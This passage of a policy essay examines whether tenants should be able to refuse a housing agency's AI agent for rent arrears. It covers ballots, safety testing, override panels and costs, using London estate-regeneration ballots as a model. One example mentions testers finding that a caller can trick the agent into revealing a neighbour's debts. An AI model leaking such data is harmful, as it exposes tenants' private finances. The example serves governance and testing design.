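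The most damaging objection is that tenants may have no real choice. New Statesman reported that residents of Custom House in east London could vote yes to 600 to 700 new homes and better shops, or vote no and get nothing. According to Estate Watch, the landlord of the West Kentish Town estate warned that a no vote would mean no major improvements for at least five to ten years. The London results are therefore weak evidence that residents liked the plans. If the housing agency let its arrears service deteriorate and then offered the AI agent as the only remedy, a yes vote would be equally weak evidence that tenants liked the agent.

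### Why safety tests and acceptance can't replace each other

Capability evaluations and acceptance can agree or disagree:

| | Tenants accept | Tenants refuse |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent passes its safety tests** | The agency may expand its use. | The agency may not expand unless an independent body overrides the refusal. For example, the agent makes few mistakes, but tenants want a person to read their files. |
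| **The agent fails a safety test** | The agency may not expand. For example, tenants like the quick replies, but testers find that a caller can trick the agent into revealing a neighbour's debts. | The agency may not expand. It must fix the fault before it asks tenants again. |

Tenants' approval must never excuse a failed safety test. Tenants can't see most faults themselves, and those who vote yes can't accept a danger on behalf of neighbours who voted no or people outside the agency. The agency should therefore test the agent before consulting tenants, and shouldn't hold a vote on a version that fails.

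Compared with relying on safety tests alone, requiring tenants' acceptance changes the agency's decision only when the agent passes the tests and tenants refuse it. The case for such a requirement therefore depends on how often people refuse systems that pass their tests, and how often they have good reason to. Nobody has measured either for AI agents.

A vote should be required only to expand the deployment. The agency must always be free to fix a security hole or take a power away from the agent without one. London has a related exception that lets landlords apply to demolish homes without a ballot when the building is unsafe.

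### Four ways to treat a refusal

| Design | Who decides | What it costs | Which agents it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | The organisation | A few meetings | Agents whose mistakes are minor and easy to correct, such as one that answers questions about rent |
| Duty to answer objections publicly | The organisation, which must publish its reasons | Several weeks of staff time | Agents that cause inconvenience or shift resources, such as one that books repairs |
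| Refusal stops expansion unless overridden | Affected people, subject to an independent body | Several months, a survey and independent advice | Agents that can cause serious harm, such as one that starts arrears proceedings |
| Full veto | Affected people alone | The same, plus any benefits that a mistaken refusal prevents | Agents that intrude on one group's own affairs or homes, where an acceptable alternative exists |

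Advice is easy to gather and can improve a system, as it did in Amsterdam, but an organisation can ignore it. Even a project that acts on tenants' advice may not let them stop it. *Scaling the Queue* (2026) describes AI that sorts complaints to New York's buildings department and recommends how staff should handle them. The researchers spoke to tenant groups in the South Bronx and Central Brooklyn, and partly as a result they made keeping homes in use one of the system's explicit aims. They also recommend suspending the system if disparities between demographic groups grow too large, if it detects fewer defects than the current method over 60 days, or if a survey of dispatchers shows too much friction. They include no similar way for tenants' opinions to stop the system.

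An organisation that must answer objections has to reveal its reasoning. If 300 tenants object that people who phone will wait longer for repairs, the agency would have to publish the waiting times and explain what it will do about them. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (Mei and Broyde, 2025) notes that American rules on some subsidised housing already require landlords to give "reasonable consideration" to concerns that tenant organisations raise. But an organisation could write a good answer and change nothing. Sahoo and colleagues call this laundering, because the organisation can treat the paperwork as proof that it acted responsibly.

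Several recent proposals would give affected people more than an advisory role. *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* (2026) describes participation as "decision authority at defined gates", with the option to pause or withdraw a system that causes harm. *The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026), a doctoral thesis based on work in Montreal, sets out a detailed procedure for city governments. A paid panel of 12 to 18 residents could block a project at the start if, for instance, its charter didn't limit forbidden uses. Once a pilot was running, the panel could only recommend suspension. A committee of the elected council would authorise high-impact systems, and an independent office would hear appeals.

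Mushkani acknowledges that no city has taken this procedure through a full cycle of purchase, use, complaint and retirement. Mushkani also warns of hollow compliance, in which a city completes every document and changes nothing, and proposes preventing this by attaching each document to a decision that somebody can block.

Mei and Broyde would let tenant councils "in some cases veto" AI that screens applicants, allocates repairs or flags unpaid rent. They base this on an early modern Protestant tradition of political thought, in which people subject to power must authorise it through their own representative bodies. But they leave open whether American law allows a tenant council to block a public agency's system, since courts limit how far governments can hand public power to private groups. A refusal that a public body can override may be easier to defend in court than a full veto, because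 that body keeps the final decision.

A full veto still makes sense for some agents. Tenants should be able to refuse an agent that listens for noise inside their homes, since the landlord can investigate complaints in other ways. Mei and Broyde would also let Native American tribal governments reject AI systems in their internal affairs, where the tribe has its own authority and outsiders lose little.

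### The housing agent, from notice to review

The invented agency would need about seven months to take its arrears plan through the third design.

In the first month, the agency sends all 10,000 tenants a notice. The notice names the one new power the agency wants to give the AI agent, lists what the agent may never do, and explains what officers will keep doing if tenants refuse. It also gives the threshold, 60% of the 1,000 tenants in arrears, and the only grounds for overriding the tenants' decision. Every tenant can comment, but only those in arrears will vote. An independent body takes charge of the survey, and an adviser whom the agency pays but can't dismiss starts answering tenants' questions.

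In the second month, outside evaluators test the agent on closed cases. In the earlier example, it made 6 mistakes in 500 cases and officers made 9, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If the same rates held over 5,000 cases, the agent would make 60 mistakes and officers 90, which would be fairly convincing evidence that the agent makes fewer mistakes. If the agent does worse than officers, or fails on security or discrimination, the process ends.

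A limited trial runs for the next three months. The survey firm invites tenants in arrears at random until 100 agree to take part. The agent drafts notices for them, but an officer reads each file and decides whether to send one. The agency suspends the trial if the agent drafts notices for people who owe nothing more often than the tests predicted, if it treats one group of tenants noticeably worse than another, or if tenants' complaints pass a level set in advance. The limit on complaints lets tenants trigger a suspension, a kind of power that *Scaling the Queue* reserves for staff.

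The trial is too small to prove that the agent is accurate. An agent that made mistakes at the officers' rate of 18 per 1,000 cases would have about a 16% chance of making none in 100. Even if the agent made no mistakes in the trial, its true error rate could plausibly be as high as 3%. But the trial can reveal problems that don't show up in closed cases, such as a notice that tenants misread, and it gives the other 900 tenants real cases to ask about.

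In the sixth month, the survey firm puts the question to all 1,000 tenants in arrears and follows up a random sample of those who don't reply. Suppose it estimates acceptance at 52%, as in the earlier example. In the seventh month, the independent body announces that tenants have refused, so the agent doesn't get its new power and officers carry on as before.

The agency now has three options. It can drop the plan. It can revise it, perhaps by having an officer approve every notice, and ask again after a fixed wait. Or it can apply within 30 days for an override from a panel that the housing regulator appoints, with some members nominated by tenants' groups. To succeed, it would have to show that:

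- the agent passed every safety test;
- the refusal would cause serious harm to identifiable people;
- no version that tenants are likely to accept would prevent that harm.

If the agency argues that it will lose £300,000 a year, the panel should turn the application down, because a loss of £30 per tenant isn't serious harm and a version with officer approval might keep part of the savings. An application might deserve to succeed if officers were so far behind that tenants who qualify for a hardship grant were ending up in court before anyone told them about it. The panel could then let the agent search rent accounts for those tenants and write to them about the grant, but should still forbid it to start proceedings. The panel should also publish its reasons and limit the permission to six months.

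The grounds for an override have to be narrow, because exceptions can remove much of what a rule is meant to cover. GLA's *Estate regeneration projects with an exemption to the Resident Ballot Requirement* (2026) describes five exemptions for which London landlords can apply. They cover infrastructure and safety, but also schemes that already had planning permission or funding when the rule began. Estate Watch says that 51 estates, about half of those then under threat, were exempt from the ballot because the Mayor had already allocated money to them. The housing agency shouldn't be able to avoid the acceptance requirement by signing a contract for the AI agent first.

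If tenants had accepted the plan, the agency would then have to keep its promises. *Left to rot* (Garbett, 2026), a report by a Green member of the London Assembly, describes how residents of the High Lane estate in Ealing voted in 2018 for a scheme that promised new homes by 2026. By early 2026 they had all moved out, and the council had no developer to build the homes. Garbett gathered much of her evidence at an event about residents' bad experiences, so it can't show how common such failures are. Estate Watch also reports that landlords on High Lane and another estate cut the share of social rented homes they had promised, and that the Mayor chose not to withdraw his funding.

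Withdrawing money from a half-finished estate would also hurt the residents, which may be why a funder would hesitate. Suspending an AI agent's new power is a more credible penalty because tenants lose nothing. The independent body can do this if tenants can no longer reach an officer as the agency promised. The monthly checks and the one-year limit described earlier also apply.

Testing and preparation would take about two months anyway, so the procedure adds five months. At £300,000 a year in savings, that delay costs £125,000. If the survey, the adviser and the trial cost another £75,000, the total is £200,000, or eight months of savings. That is a reasonable price when the agent is being given a power that can lead to eviction, but the procedure would be far too expensive for a small change to how the agent books repairs. If that change saved £20,000 a year, the £75,000 alone would take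 almost four years to recover.

### Who should hold the gate?

The laboratory that sells the underlying model usually shouldn't be the one required to get affected people's acceptance. The same model might help an agency collect rent, a hospital schedule operations and another customer translate novels. The laboratory doesn't know who the agency's tenants are or which powers the agency has given the agent. It would have to find and survey a different group for every customer, and a refusal by 1,000 tenants would be no reason to withdraw the model from the hospital.

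Laboratories should still control dangers that a model poses wherever a customer uses it, such as an ability to break into computer systems. They can also give customers test results and tools for switching an agent off. But if only one laboratory's terms of use required affected people's acceptance, a landlord could buy from a competitor, which is the problem in Sahoo's model.

The organisation that deploys the agent knows the most about what the agent will do and whom it will affect. The organisation should pay for the acceptance process and obey the result, but it should not run the vote or judge its own request for an override.

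A regulator is best placed to set the rule. It can bind every landlord, so that careful ones don't lose out, and it can appoint the panel that hears requests for an override. But regulators may be slow and know little about a particular estate, so a local independent body should run the vote and check afterwards that the agency keeps its promises.

Cities could act sooner, because they can attach conditions to money and contracts. The Mayor of London has no general power to order landlords to hold ballots, as MayorWatch's *Mayor to impose binding resident ballots in return for funding* explains, so he made ballots a condition of his grants. A city could do the same for housing agencies that use AI agents. It could also put Mushkani's procurement terms into its contracts, which would give outside auditors access to an agent's records and let the city pause the agent. Such conditions apply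 only to organisations that want the city's money or business, so they would be a good way to test an acceptance requirement before a regulator imposes one on everyone.
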